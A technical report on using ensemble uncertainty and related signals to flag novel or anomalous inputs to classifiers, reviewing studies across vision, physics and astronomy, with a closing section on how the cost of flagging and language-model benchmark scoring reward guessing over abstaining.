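The second kind of error is low uncertainty on new inputs. The networks' uncertainty was as low on the "striped" images in a collection of textures as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and several sets of unfamiliar images, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

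They found the same problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was correct on 96% of examples from its own dataset, but at the usual 95% threshold, its uncertainty scores missed more than 90% of the examples from each of two other datasets. The better evidence of a failure comes from the dataset that pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, because that is a different task. The other dataset uses the same three labels, so an open-set classifier is often right to accept its examples.

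In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, losing the difference between them, because nothing in the task required it to tell them apart. A score based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network calculates its class probabilities from the same features, so an uncertainty score would be based on no better information.

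How much these failures matter depends on the gate's purpose. Flagging a photograph of both a keyboard and a mouse is a mistake if the gate is only meant to find new classes, but it is useful if a reviewer should also see inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Missing the textures is a failure for either purpose.

### Does disagreement fade as training data grow?

Li and colleagues argue that this criticism also applies to an ensemble's disagreement, even though disagreement is supposed to measure lack of knowledge rather than ambiguity. They imagine a classifier trained on unlimited photographs of cats and dogs. The data would determine every weight in the network, so the uncertainty about the weights, and with it the epistemic uncertainty, would fall to zero. The classifier could still be shown an aeroplane, which it has never seen, so epistemic uncertainty does not measure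 novelty.

They tested the idea by taking a network already trained on ImageNet, keeping its features fixed, and training only a new final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Instead of a single set of weights for that layer, they estimated a bell-shaped distribution over weights using the Laplace approximation. As they added training examples from these classes, the distribution narrowed and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection fell towards the level of a network with a single set of weights.

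The experiment is weaker evidence about deep ensembles. With fixed features, a final layer of this kind has essentially one best set of weights, and enough data will always lead to it. The members of a deep ensemble also learn their own features, and many different sets of weights can fit the same photographs equally well. Jain and Bates found that most of the disagreement in such ensembles comes from the random seeds rather than the limited data, so more photographs of cats and dogs might not remove all the disagreement about aeroplanes. Members tend to agree more as data accumulate, but their agreement on aeroplanes may not grow as fast as their agreement on cats.

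Before deployment, an engineer can check how more training data affects the gate by leaving one class out, training ensembles on a tenth, a third and all of the remaining data, and measuring the AUROC for detecting the missing class each time. If the AUROC falls as the data grow, the gate will probably get worse as the training set expands.

### When uncertainty is still a good guide

A gate can work even if its score measures the wrong thing, as long as anomalies usually score higher than known-class inputs. This is the best reply to Li and colleagues, and it can be stated precisely using the optimal rule. If the density ratio always rises as the top probability falls, both terms of the rule rise together. Ranking inputs by uncertainty then gives the same order as ranking them by the full rule, so some fixed threshold on uncertainty makes the same decisions.

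In the invented test set from the start of the report, the ratio between the share of anomalies and the share of known-class inputs rises with uncertainty. The high-uncertainty band contains 50% of the anomalies and 1% of the known-class inputs, a ratio of 50. The ratio is 7.5 in the medium band and about 0.2 in the low band. Judging by these three bands, ignoring densities would not make a gate for that test set any worse. Inputs A and B don't fit this pattern, because the probable fox has the higher reported confidence.

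In real data, uncertainty and novelty are often related closely enough for one to help detect the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUROC of 0.95 for separating photographs of scenes from photographs of objects would be impossible if the two were unrelated. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple scores such as the top probability remain highly competitive on the standard benchmarks, and that training on large, varied data with many classes generally improves detection. A network that has to separate 1,000 kinds of object must learn many more features than one that separates cats from dogs, so more of what is unusual about a new object can affect its output. But scale didn't remove the problem. With the largest network Li and colleagues tested, which was pretrained on images from across the internet, a simple classifier still couldn't fully separate ImageNet's classes from others, even when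 trained on labelled examples of both groups.

Knowing the optimal rule also doesn't guarantee better decisions, because somebody has to estimate the density ratio without examples of the outliers, and a poor estimate can be worse than none. Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the ratio with existing novelty scores and compared the result with a plain confidence threshold. They measured the average penalty for mistakes across rejection rates, counting an accepted outlier as three times as bad as a wrong label. With a novelty score based on the size of an image's internal features, their rule did better than the confidence threshold in every test where CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes, but worse in all eight tests where ImageNet did. With a different novelty score, the rule did better in five of those eight tests and worse in three.

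### Faults that lie between known conditions

A new condition that falls between two known ones is a favourable case for an uncertainty gate. In *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) studied faults in a chiller, a machine that cools water for a building's air conditioning. Their data contain six kinds of fault at four levels of severity. In the hardest version of the test, they trained the classifiers only on normal operation and severe faults, then tested them on mild faults. They did the same with photographs of eyes at different stages of diabetic eye disease.

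The classifiers almost never missed a severe fault, but single classifiers missed many of the mild ones. A classifier trained on normal data and severe faults can put its boundary almost anywhere in the gap between them, and a mild fault on the wrong side of that boundary is classified as normal. Each member of the ensemble was trained on a different random sample of the training data, so their boundaries fell in different places. As a result, some members classified a fault in the middle of the gap as a fault, while others classified it as normal.

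Jin and colleagues used this in two steps. The ensemble first labelled each input "normal" or "fault", with a threshold that limited false alarms. A person then checked the "normal" labels the ensemble was least certain about. Assuming the person always corrected the mistakes, ensembles of only five members left far fewer faults undiscovered than single classifiers did. Ensembles of decision trees kept improving with more members, while ensembles of neural networks gained less, probably because each network was stronger on its own.

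The method worked less well on the mildest faults. Their readings are so close to normal that they fall on the "normal" side of nearly every member's boundary, so the members agree on the wrong label. Jin and colleagues suggest moving the boundaries closer to the normal data, which catches more of these faults but produces more false alarms.

They also compared two uncertainty scores, the averaged prediction's closeness to the decision threshold and the variance of the members' predictions. The first found more of the missed faults, and checking inputs flagged by either score was hardly better than using the first alone. Their supporting theorem assumes that an input's average prediction determines the variance. Under that assumption the variance can't add any information to the average, so the experiments are the better evidence.

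A comparison method that learned only what normal operation looks like, and flagged anything outside that region, did worse than the classifiers on both mild and severe faults. Distance from normal data is closer to a measure of unfamiliarity, yet it was less useful here. The classifiers had an advantage because they had been trained on severe faults, which change the same sensor readings as mild faults but by more. They would not have that advantage with a new kind of fault that affected different sensors. "Fault" is also still the correct label for a mild fault, so the study is about unfamiliar examples of a known class rather than an entirely new class.

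### Detecting new particles with a classifier for known ones

In particle physics, a classifier for known particles also detected simulated new ones well. When protons collide at high energy, they produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Most come from ordinary quarks and gluons, and physicists call these QCD jets. Heavier particles, such as W bosons and top quarks, produce jets with a different internal structure, and an undiscovered particle might do the same.

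In *Invariant representation driven neural classifier for anti-QCD jet tagging*, Cheng and Courville (2022) trained an ensemble of ten networks to sort simulated jets into QCD, W and top, with 350,000 examples of each. They tested it on jets from hypothetical particles absent from the training data. The anomaly score was the probability that a jet was not QCD.

The networks initially relied heavily on jet mass, because W and top jets each have a characteristic mass. To prevent this, the researchers generated W and top jets with many different masses, so that all three classes had the same mass distribution. This forced the networks to use the jets' internal structure. The table shows the ensemble's AUROC for separating each simulated new signal from QCD jets.

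| New signal | With mass as a clue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy particle that decays through two very light ones | 0.786 | 0.940 |
| Heavy particle that decays through two heavier ones | 0.878 | 0.828 |
| Top quark with an unusually light W boson | 0.774 | 0.849 |

Removing mass, the most obvious clue, improved detection for two of the three signals. This fits the argument that detection depends on which features training encourages. Mass helps separate the known classes but is a poor guide to new ones, much like the snout that leads a network to label an aeroplane a dog. The method of removal also mattered, since penalising the network for any link between its output and the mass instead lowered the AUROC to between 0.60 and 0.74.

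At the threshold that caught half of the jets from the easiest signal, the ensemble wrongly flagged about 1 in 51 QCD jets. It also outperformed an earlier detector trained without class labels, which Cheng and Courville used for comparison, on all three signals. Using ten networks instead of one added no more than 0.006 to the AUROC, so nearly all of the success came from the features rather than the ensemble.

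The result supports using classifiers as anomaly detectors, but it is weaker evidence for uncertainty gates, because the anomaly score doesn't measure entropy or disagreement. If the networks confidently classified a new particle's jet as a top jet, it would still get a high score, because a top jet is not a QCD jet. An uncertainty gate would accept the same jet and label it "top". Scoring jets by how unlike QCD they are suits a search in which nearly all of the background belongs to one class and the other known classes are easy to account for separately. The same method wouldn't suit the cat-or-dog classifier, where flagging everything that isn't a cat would flag every dog. All the new signals were simulated, so the study shows only what such a detector could find.

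### When every member makes the same mistake

*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which all of an ensemble's members confidently chose the same wrong class. ASTRANet's six members sort objects that suddenly brighten in the sky, such as exploding stars, into seven known classes. They use each object's spectrum, which records its brightness at each wavelength. A separate anomaly test combines 16 scores, most of which measure how unusual a spectrum's internal features are, and converts the result into a conformal p-value.

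One test object was a blazar, a galaxy whose central black hole sends a jet of matter towards Earth. Blazars were not among the known classes. The ensemble members gave an average probability of 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, to "cataclysmic variable", a pair of stars in which one pulls matter from the other. The anomaly test flagged the object with a p-value of 0.046. Blazars and cataclysmic variables can both have a smooth blue spectrum with few distinguishing features. The ensemble gave the same wrong label to 10 of the 11 blazar spectra in the test.

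The table shows this object and four others that Sasli and colleagues chose to illustrate different kinds of failure. None of them belongs to a known class.

| True type | Ensemble's top class | Average probability and spread | Anomaly p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blazar | Cataclysmic variable | 93% ± 5 | 0.046 |
| Calcium-rich explosion | Cataclysmic variable | 46% ± 14 | about 0.12 |
| Afterglow of a gamma-ray burst | Cataclysmic variable | 76% ± 22 | far below 0.01 |
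| Fast blue transient | Cataclysmic variable | 72% ± 20 | about 0.009 |
| Long gamma-ray burst | Star torn apart by a black hole | 52% ± 18 | about 0.087 |

The members disagreed much more about the other four objects, which supports using ensembles. With a limit of 5%, the anomaly test would have missed two of those four, the calcium-rich explosion and the long gamma-ray burst, although the members clearly disagreed about both. Neither signal alone was enough to flag all five objects.

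The p-value of 0.046 is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from comparing the blazar with only 60 known calibration spectra that the ensemble labelled "cataclysmic variable". On held-out known spectra with that label, a limit of 2.5% falsely flagged about 8%. A p-value just under 5% could therefore be fairly common among genuine cataclysmic variables.

Sasli and colleagues collected 289 spectra from 11 types of object that they had left out of training. At a false-flag rate of 1%, four scores based on the ensemble's class probabilities together detected 22 of the spectra (8%), while six scores based on distances between features detected 86. Combining all 16 scores detected 99, and 238 after the researchers retrained the networks to push examples of unusual objects away from the known classes. The last two figures depend on having anomalies to learn from. The detector was never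 trained on the spectra it was tested on, but it had usually been trained on other examples of the same types.

Uncertainty, measured by the ensemble's top probability, was better than the anomaly score at finding mistakes on the known classes. The ensemble mislabelled 456 of 3,396 known-class spectra, and top probability separated these from the correctly labelled ones with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.830 for the anomaly score and 0.806 for mutual information. When members disagree about a new object, their disagreement may look the same as it does on an ordinary mistake. The spread of 14 points for the calcium-rich explosion was about the average for known spectra that the ensemble wrongly called cataclysmic variables. A gate would flag both, and a person would have to work out which was new.

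Adding more networks to an ensemble doesn't necessarily stop them from agreeing on a wrong class. In *Optimization of Deep Learning Models for Radio Galaxy Classification*, Denzel, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks sorted radio telescope images into six classes by the number of separate parts and bright peaks in each source. The reference labels came from volunteers in a public science project. On average, 27.66 of the 30 networks chose the same class, and on some images all 30 agreed on a class that differed from the reference.

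For 45 test images, about 5% of the total, the ensemble's average prediction differed from the reference label by more than six times the spread of the members' predictions. That spread reflects only the members' random starting points. If it measured the chance of being wrong, differences that large would almost never occur.

When Denzel and colleagues inspected these images, they found two likely explanations. For some images, the reference label may be wrong, or the image may be too unclear for anyone to label reliably, in which case the networks' shared answer could be the better one. For others, the networks' input was at fault. The researchers had rescaled the brightness of every image before training to bring out faint detail, and in some images this also brightened the background noise until it looked like an extra part of the galaxy. All 30 networks received the same altered images,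 so they all counted the same false parts.

The study used only images from known classes, so it doesn't show how often ensembles miss new ones, but it does suggest a way to make shared mistakes less likely. Members that differ only in their seeds all inherit the flaws in the data and its preparation. If some of the 30 networks had received images with a different brightness scale, they might have counted the parts correctly, and a gate could have detected the disagreement. Giving a single network both versions of each image, as separate colour channels, raised its accuracy from 83% to 86%, but the researchers didn't test an ensemble whose members received different versions.

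## Adding a second signal or training an anomaly class

An uncertainty threshold can't reliably catch an aeroplane that every ensemble member confidently labels a dog. Engineers can deal with such inputs in three ways.

| Remedy | Extra data needed | When the system flags an input |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second signal | None in the simplest version | Its uncertainty or its distance from the training data is too high |
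| Train members to disagree | Unlabelled inputs, including some from new classes | The members' probabilities differ too much |
| Train an anomaly class | Real or artificial outliers | The anomaly class is the most probable, or uncertainty is too high |

### Flagging inputs that are uncertain or far from the training data

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, sorted existing detectors into two groups. Some look for class probabilities that are spread out, and others look for inputs with little support in the training data. They proposed flagging an input *x* on either ground:

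$$H(p) > \delta_a \quad \text{or} \quad \max_k q_k(x) < \delta_e$$

Here *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the class probabilities, $q_k(x)$ is the density of class *k* at *x*, and the two δs are thresholds. The confidently labelled aeroplane has low entropy, but its density should be low under both "cat" and "dog", so the rule can still flag it.

Density is hard to estimate for raw images, so most systems measure distance between a network's internal features instead. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance from the average of the known examples, which adjusts for how much those examples vary in each direction. For example, a gap of 4 units counts as 2 in a direction where their standard deviation is 2.

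An "either" rule, which flags an input if at least one gate does, catches more anomalies but also produces more false flags. Suppose an uncertainty gate catches 60% of anomalies and a distance gate catches 50%, each with a false-flag rate of 5%. If their decisions are independent, both gates miss 40% × 50% = 20% of anomalies, so the combined detection rate is 80%. But both gates pass only 95% × 95% = 90.25% of known-class inputs, so the false-flag rate nearly doubles to 9.75%.

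| Rule | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Flag precision if 1% of inputs are anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty alone | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| Distance alone | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Either | 80% | 9.75% | 8% |
| Both | 30% | 0.25% | 55% |

A fair comparison holds the false-flag rate fixed. With conformal p-values, flagging an input when either p-value is at most 2.5% keeps the average false-flag rate to 5% or less, however closely the signals are related. If these stricter thresholds lower the separate detection rates to 50% and 40%, this rule still catches 70% of anomalies. If the rates fall to 35% and 25%, it catches only 51%, and the engineer would do better with uncertainty alone at a 5% threshold.

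Kaur and colleagues showed the benefit of combining signals on points in a plane, with two known classes shaped like half-moons and three clusters of outliers. Maximum probability and Mahalanobis distance together caught 63% of the outliers. A different pair of signals caught 96%, and all four caught 99.6%. Every combination accepted 95% of the known points, so the improvement didn't come from flagging more of them. The first pair did badly partly because its distance measure treated both half-moons as one oval cloud, which can make it miss outliers in the gaps.

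For photographs, they replaced the "either" rule with a weighted sum of the signals, in which very low uncertainty can cancel out a large distance. They fitted the weights to a small sample that included OOD images, but they report similar results using deliberately altered known images instead.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data and thresholds that accepted 95% of it, the sum caught 83% of house-number images in one type of network, compared with 73% for the best single signal. It also caught 51% of images of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble the known ships, cars and birds, compared with 38% for the best single signal. In another type of network, it caught only 32% of these similar images, slightly fewer than maximum probability alone.

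*COOD* (2024) reports a larger gain from combining many measures. The combination raised the detection rate from 54.3% to 83.3% at a false-flag rate of 1%, with photographs of plant and animal species as the known data and ImageNet photographs as outliers. The measures that mattered varied by task.

### SPECTRE-G2 and the choice of signals

A more recent system, SPECTRE-G2 (Ray, 2026, *Beyond a Single Signal*), calculates eight signals for each input, plus a ninth for small tables of data. The signals include predictive entropy, mutual information, two Mahalanobis distances and the output of a classifier trained to separate known data from random noise. They come from an ensemble of five networks and a few separately trained models.

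The final score uses only one or two of these signals. To choose them, Ray makes artificial outliers from random noise and by extrapolating beyond pairs of training examples, then ranks the signals by their AUROC for separating these outliers from known data. If the best signal's AUROC is at least 0.72, the system uses that signal alone. Otherwise, it averages the best two. The score can therefore miss an anomaly that is extreme only on an unselected signal, whereas a rule that flags an input when any signal is extreme would catch it.

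The table shows AUROC for four of Ray's 12 tests, averaged over five runs.

| Anomaly | Deep ensemble | Mahalanobis distance | SPECTRE-G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New type of object in a simulated grid | 0.531 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Photographs with inverted brightness | 0.690 | 0.530 | 0.734 |
| Blurred photographs | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.824 |
| Photographs with a red tint | 0.517 | 0.510 | 0.540 |

The deep ensemble missed the new object almost completely, while distance detected it easily. For inverted photographs, the ensemble did much better than distance. Engineers rarely know in advance which signal a new anomaly will affect, which is the strongest reason to measure several.

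SPECTRE-G2 had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 tests, but often by very little. On the inverted photographs, for example, another method came close with 0.733. The altered photographs still belonged to known classes, so an open-set classifier should accept the ones it can label correctly.

Two of the tests used census data and had nothing for a detector to find. Ray created the anomalies by changing people's income category, which is the label to predict, and apparently left the inputs, such as age and education, unchanged. Ten of the 12 competing methods had exactly the same AUROC in both tests, as one would expect if the inputs were identical. SPECTRE-G2 scored highest in both, but its AUROC of about 0.513 was barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

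Removing any one signal lowered the average AUROC on artificial data by less than 0.002. Ray takes this as evidence that the signals complement one another. A simpler explanation is that most of them never enter the score.

A second signal also can't recover information that the network has discarded. Li and colleagues' network, for example, gave dogs nearly the same features as cats. Measuring distance in a separately trained network might help, because its features could preserve the difference.

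### Training members to disagree about new inputs

An engineer can make the ensemble members' disagreement more useful instead of adding another signal. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) does this with unlabelled data. In its example, a hospital already has a classifier for X-rays and wants to check each week for new diseases. Each week's X-rays are unlabelled, but some will show a new disease if one is spreading.

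For the cat-or-dog classifier, with aeroplanes among the unlabelled photographs, the procedure would be:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled photographs of cats and dogs.
2. Make two copies of it, which will become the members.
3. For one member, label every unlabelled photograph "cat". For the other, label every one "dog".
4. Continue training each member on the original photographs together with its newly labelled ones.
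5. Stop when accuracy on held-out photographs of cats and dogs is highest.

With more known classes, an engineer can train more members and give each a different label for the unlabelled data.

The method depends on stopping training at the right time. When a member trains on unlabelled dog images that have been given the label "cat", those labels conflict with the many correctly labelled dogs in the original data, and networks tend to learn conflicting labels late. The original data has no aeroplanes to contradict the "cat" label, so the member learns to label aeroplanes as cats much sooner. At the right moment, both members still classify dogs correctly, but one labels an aeroplane a cat and the other labels it a dog. If training continues too long, they also disagree about ordinary cats and dogs, which produces false flags.

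Țifrea and colleagues proved that a suitable stopping point exists for a simple two-layer network when the data form well-separated clusters of similar size and few examples in each cluster are mislabeled. For larger networks, they use held-out accuracy to choose when to stop. In a test with house-number digits, that accuracy began to fall after seven passes through the data.

The gate scores an input by comparing the class probabilities from each pair of ensemble members. For each pair, it adds up the absolute differences and halves the total, then it averages the results over all pairs. Two members that give 95/5 and 5/95 score 0.9, while two that both give 50/50 score 0. The gate flags inputs that score above a threshold, which an engineer can set using held-out examples of the known classes.

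The method depends on this pairwise score. Across six tests with five members, it averaged an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for predictive entropy. When the known data had 100 classes, entropy did worse than chance at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.36. This is probably because five members, each certain of a different class, give an entropy of only 1.61, while a known image that leaves the members undecided among many classes can score higher.

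The hardest tests split one dataset in half, treating some classes as known and the rest as new. The table compares an ordinary ensemble of five models with an ensemble of three trained to disagree with each other. The false-flag rate is the share of known-class images wrongly flagged as new when the threshold catches 95% of the new images.

| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, trained to disagree | False flags, ordinary | False flags, trained to disagree |
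|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | 0.92 | 0.95 | 31% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 61% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 65% | 59% |

The trained members did better on all three datasets, although a gate that flags 43% of known images would be impractical for most uses. On a collection of medical image tests, the method's average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. But it failed on some of them, including one with new diseases in chest X-rays, where its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

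These tests also gave the method plenty of new examples to learn from, since half of the unlabelled images came from new classes. The test images came from the same source. Țifrea and colleagues found that the method works over a wide range of proportions of new-class images, but the unlabelled data must contain at least a few examples of the new class. The method is therefore poorly suited to rare, one-off anomalies, and it can't warn in real time of a class appearing for the first time.

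The members may also learn to disagree about changes unrelated to new classes. When the unlabelled data included heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method separated them from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. In an open-set classifier, the gate could therefore flag ordinary cats and dogs photographed through a dirty lens.

### Adding an anomaly class to the network

A learned anomaly class is an extra output of the network, not a label that a gate adds afterwards. The engineer labels a set of outliers "anomaly" and trains the network on them alongside the known classes.

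The extra output lets the network assign probability to "neither". Suppose the aeroplane scores −6 for cat and −2 for dog, as before. If the trained network gives it 3 for "anomaly", softmax assigns that class a probability of 99%. But if the training outliers were unlike aeroplanes and the network gives it −7 for "anomaly", that class gets less than 1% and "dog" still gets 98%.

Researchers sometimes call the probability of this extra class "negative objectness", because they refer to the training outliers as negatives. Combining it with uncertainty about the known classes gives the score

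$$s(x) = p_{anomaly} - \max_k p_k$$

where *k* runs over the known classes only. The table shows how this works for four invented inputs.

| Input | Dog | Cat | Anomaly | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 97% | 2% | 1% | −0.96 |
| Anomaly that resembles the training outliers | 3% | 2% | 95% | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar anomaly, uncertain label | 40% | 35% | 25% | −0.15 |
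| Unfamiliar anomaly, confident label | 98% | 1% | 1% | −0.97 |

By itself, the learned class catches only the second input. A threshold of −0.5 on the combined score also catches the third, because that input's low top probability raises its score. Neither part of the score helps catch the fourth, which scores slightly lower than the real dog. Like an ordinary uncertainty gate, the combined score can also flag an ambiguous photograph of a known class.

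### Starting an anomaly class from noise

Real outliers may be hard to collect, so some methods create artificial ones. *VOS* (2022) fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class, then draws outliers from its unlikely edges. These are closer to the known classes than random noise is. But because they are points in the network's own feature space, they may not help with a new class whose features overlap with a known class's.

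Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, start with random noise and replace it with more useful examples as training proceeds. TIE trains a single classifier with an extra "garbage" class, which at first contains only noise. It then repeats three steps 20 times:

1. Train the classifier on the known classes and the garbage class.
2. Train a second network, called a generator, to produce images that the classifier assigns to each class.
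3. Move generated images with high uncertainty into the garbage class.

"High" means more than half a standard deviation above the average uncertainty of the training images. The generated images look like noise at first and later begin to resemble the known classes. The garbage class therefore collects images that the classifier partly associates with a known class but can't label confidently.

When TIE's classifier is in use, it flags an input if the most probable class is garbage, the learned anomaly class. If another class is more probable, it can still flag the input when the uncertainty is above a threshold.

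Suhail and colleagues trained classifiers on each of six image datasets and tested them on the other five. They compared TIE with a garbage class that stayed fixed throughout training. The table shows the share of outliers that each method assigned to the garbage class when CIFAR-10 was the known dataset.

| Source of outliers | Fixed garbage class | TIE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46.9% | 97.8% |
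| Clothing | 36.8% | 95.7% |
| House numbers | 25.1% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 83.6% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs of 200 kinds of object) | 37.0% | 81.4% |

Across 30 pairs of datasets, the fixed class caught between 23% and 47% of outliers, while TIE caught between 80% and 99%. Learning to reject noise wasn't enough to reject most real images. TIE wasn't trained on the outlier datasets either, so its generated examples helped it recognise anomalies unlike anything in its training data.

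TIE's false-flag rate is unclear because its errors include both images wrongly sent to the garbage class and images given the wrong known label. Its accuracy was 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 54.8% on TinyImageNet, where many of the errors could be false flags. Suhail and colleagues didn't compare TIE with an ordinary ensemble, so the results don't show that training an anomaly class is better than using an uncertainty gate.

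The uncertainty threshold helped little with outliers that the garbage class had missed. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, a threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 61% to 82% of these outliers. For CIFAR-100, the garbage class caught 83.6% of outliers and the threshold would catch about a third of the rest, bringing the total to about 89%.

The near-perfect results that Suhail and colleagues highlight are for simpler images and mostly depend on Mahalanobis distance rather than TIE's uncertainty score. With handwritten digits as the known data, distance missed less than 1% of the remaining outliers from each source, while the uncertainty score missed between 7% and 46%. For CIFAR-10, however, distance missed more than 90% of the remaining outliers from three of the five sources.

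### Does the class recognise unfamiliar anomalies?

A trained anomaly class is another label learned from examples, so it may detect only the kinds of outlier in those examples. Li and colleagues' criticism of uncertainty gates therefore applies to this class too.

Țifrea and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect evidence. One method they tested, outlier exposure, trains a network to spread its probabilities evenly on known outliers instead of adding a class. The outliers came from a large collection of small photographs. When house numbers were the known data, the network separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 1.00. But learning to be uncertain about photographs of objects did little to help it recognise new digits. When half of the digits were known and half were new, the AUROC fell to 0.85, below the 0.92 of an ordinary ensemble.

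Training on noise as an outlier also gives mixed results. In Ray's tests, the noise-trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.80 on blurred photographs, but only 0.62 on inverted ones and 0.50 on red-tinted ones.

TIE's results are more encouraging, but its outliers all came from other datasets. The split-dataset results show that a new class from the same source as the known ones can be much harder to detect. To test a trained anomaly class properly, an engineer can leave one class out of the known data, keep everything similar to it out of the training outliers, and measure how many examples of the omitted class the system flags.

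## Comparing a gated classifier with one that must always answer

An uncertainty gate prevents some mistakes, but it also withholds some correct labels. Comparing a gated classifier with one that must always answer therefore requires deciding how bad a flag is relative to a mistake. Many common measures include such a weighting implicitly.

Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier receives 1,000 photographs, of which 900 show cats or dogs and 100 show other things. The table gives the results with and without a gate.

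| Outcome | Forced choice | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Known input, correct label | 810 | 765 |
| Known input, wrong label | 90 | 45 |
| New input, given a known label | 100 | 20 |
| Known input, flagged | 0 | 90 |
| New input, flagged | 0 | 80 |

The forced-choice classifier mislabels 190 inputs, including all 100 new ones, which it cannot get right. The gate flags 170 inputs: 80 new ones, 45 cats and dogs that the classifier would have mislabelled, and 45 that it would have labelled correctly. That leaves 65 errors among 830 answers.

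### How much a flag can cost

If each error costs 1 and each flag costs *d*, forced choice costs 190 and the gate costs 65 + 170*d*. The gate is cheaper when

$$65 + 170d < 190, \quad \text{which means} \quad d < \frac{125}{170} \approx 0.735$$

The classifier would have got 73.5% of the flagged inputs wrong, so if an error costs £100, the gate saves money only if handling a flag costs less than £73.50. That cost includes the reviewer's time, the delay and any mistakes the reviewer makes.

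That share depends on how many inputs are new. With no new inputs, the gate flags 90 of the 900 cats and dogs, and half of those flags prevent an error, so the limit falls to 0.5. The gate also lowers the share of the 900 labeled correctly from 90% to 85%. If the gate's rates stay the same, the limit is 0.54 when 1% of inputs are new and 0.89 when 30% are. A test set with a far higher share of anomalies than occurs in use therefore makes the gate look better than it is.

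Some errors may also do more harm than others. If calling an aeroplane a dog does three times as much harm as calling a cat a dog, the total harm from errors is 90 + 300 = 390 with forced choice, and the remaining errors with the gate add up to 45 + 60 = 105. The gate is then worth using as long as each flag does less than 285/170, or about 1.7, times as much harm as calling a cat a dog.

A gate can beat forced choice and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a flag has a loss of 0.6, and the gate flags 170 inputs. The classifier would mislabel 95 of the 100 most uncertain inputs and 30 of the other 70. Flagging the first 100 reduces the loss by 95 − 60 = 35, but flagging the other 70 increases it by 42 − 30 = 12. The gate therefore reduces the total loss by 23, less than the 35 from a higher uncertainty threshold that flags only the first 100.

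### Measures at one threshold

Counting "anomaly" as one more class gives each method a single accuracy figure, 81% for forced choice and 84.5% for the gate. The gate gains the 80 new inputs it flags and loses the 45 cats and dogs whose correct labels it withholds. Flagging the 45 cats and dogs that the classifier would have mislabelled doesn't change its accuracy, because "anomaly" is also the wrong label for them. An otherwise identical gate that accepted those mislabelled inputs would also score 84.5%, but it would give 110 inputs a wrong cat or dog label instead of 65.

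This accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. The gate scores higher than forced choice only if there are at least 57 new inputs for every 900 known ones, even if flagging an input has almost no downside.

Accuracy among answered inputs, by contrast, favours gates that answer very few inputs. The gate here is right on 765 of its 830 answers, or 92%, but a gate that answered only the clearest photograph would probably score 100%. Hendrickx and colleagues call this measure prediction quality and describe two alternatives. One, rejection quality, compares the share of would-be mistakes among flagged inputs, here 73.5%, with the share among all inputs, here 19%. It favours gates that flag very few inputs.

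Combined quality counts an input as a success if the system either labels it correctly or flags a would-be mistake. Forced choice scores 81% and the gate scores 89%. When different gates are added to the same classifier, combined quality ranks them as if a flag were half as bad as an error. It could mislead a hospital where a missed diagnosis is a hundred times as bad as a review.

### Language-model tests that reward guessing

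Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for abstaining. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating this rule in the prompt. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. The same four researchers repeated their criticism of accuracy-based tests in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile at 80% confidence or more, but it doesn't tell the systems about the penalty because it aims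 to measure how they behave as sold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, with 1 − *τ* points for a correct answer, −*τ* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of scoring is Chow's rule. A deduction of 4 points is equivalent to counting a flag as 0.2 of an error. A model can follow such rules well only if it has a good estimate of its own chance of being right.

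### Error against coverage

An error–coverage curve compares gates across all thresholds. To draw it, an engineer sorts the inputs from least to most uncertain and calculates the error rate among the accepted inputs at each coverage. In the example, the error rate is 19% at full coverage and 65/830, or 7.8%, at 83% coverage. Flagging inputs at random would keep the error rate near 19% at every coverage, so the drop comes from the uncertainty score.

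An engineer can use the curve to compare two gates at the same coverage, but should check how coverage is defined. Some papers count only known inputs, which raises the figure here from 83% to 90%. Hendrickx and colleagues also note that some systems don't let users set the rejection rate directly, and that others must be completely retrained to change it. To compare an uncertainty gate with such a system, an engineer can set the gate's threshold to match the other system's coverage.

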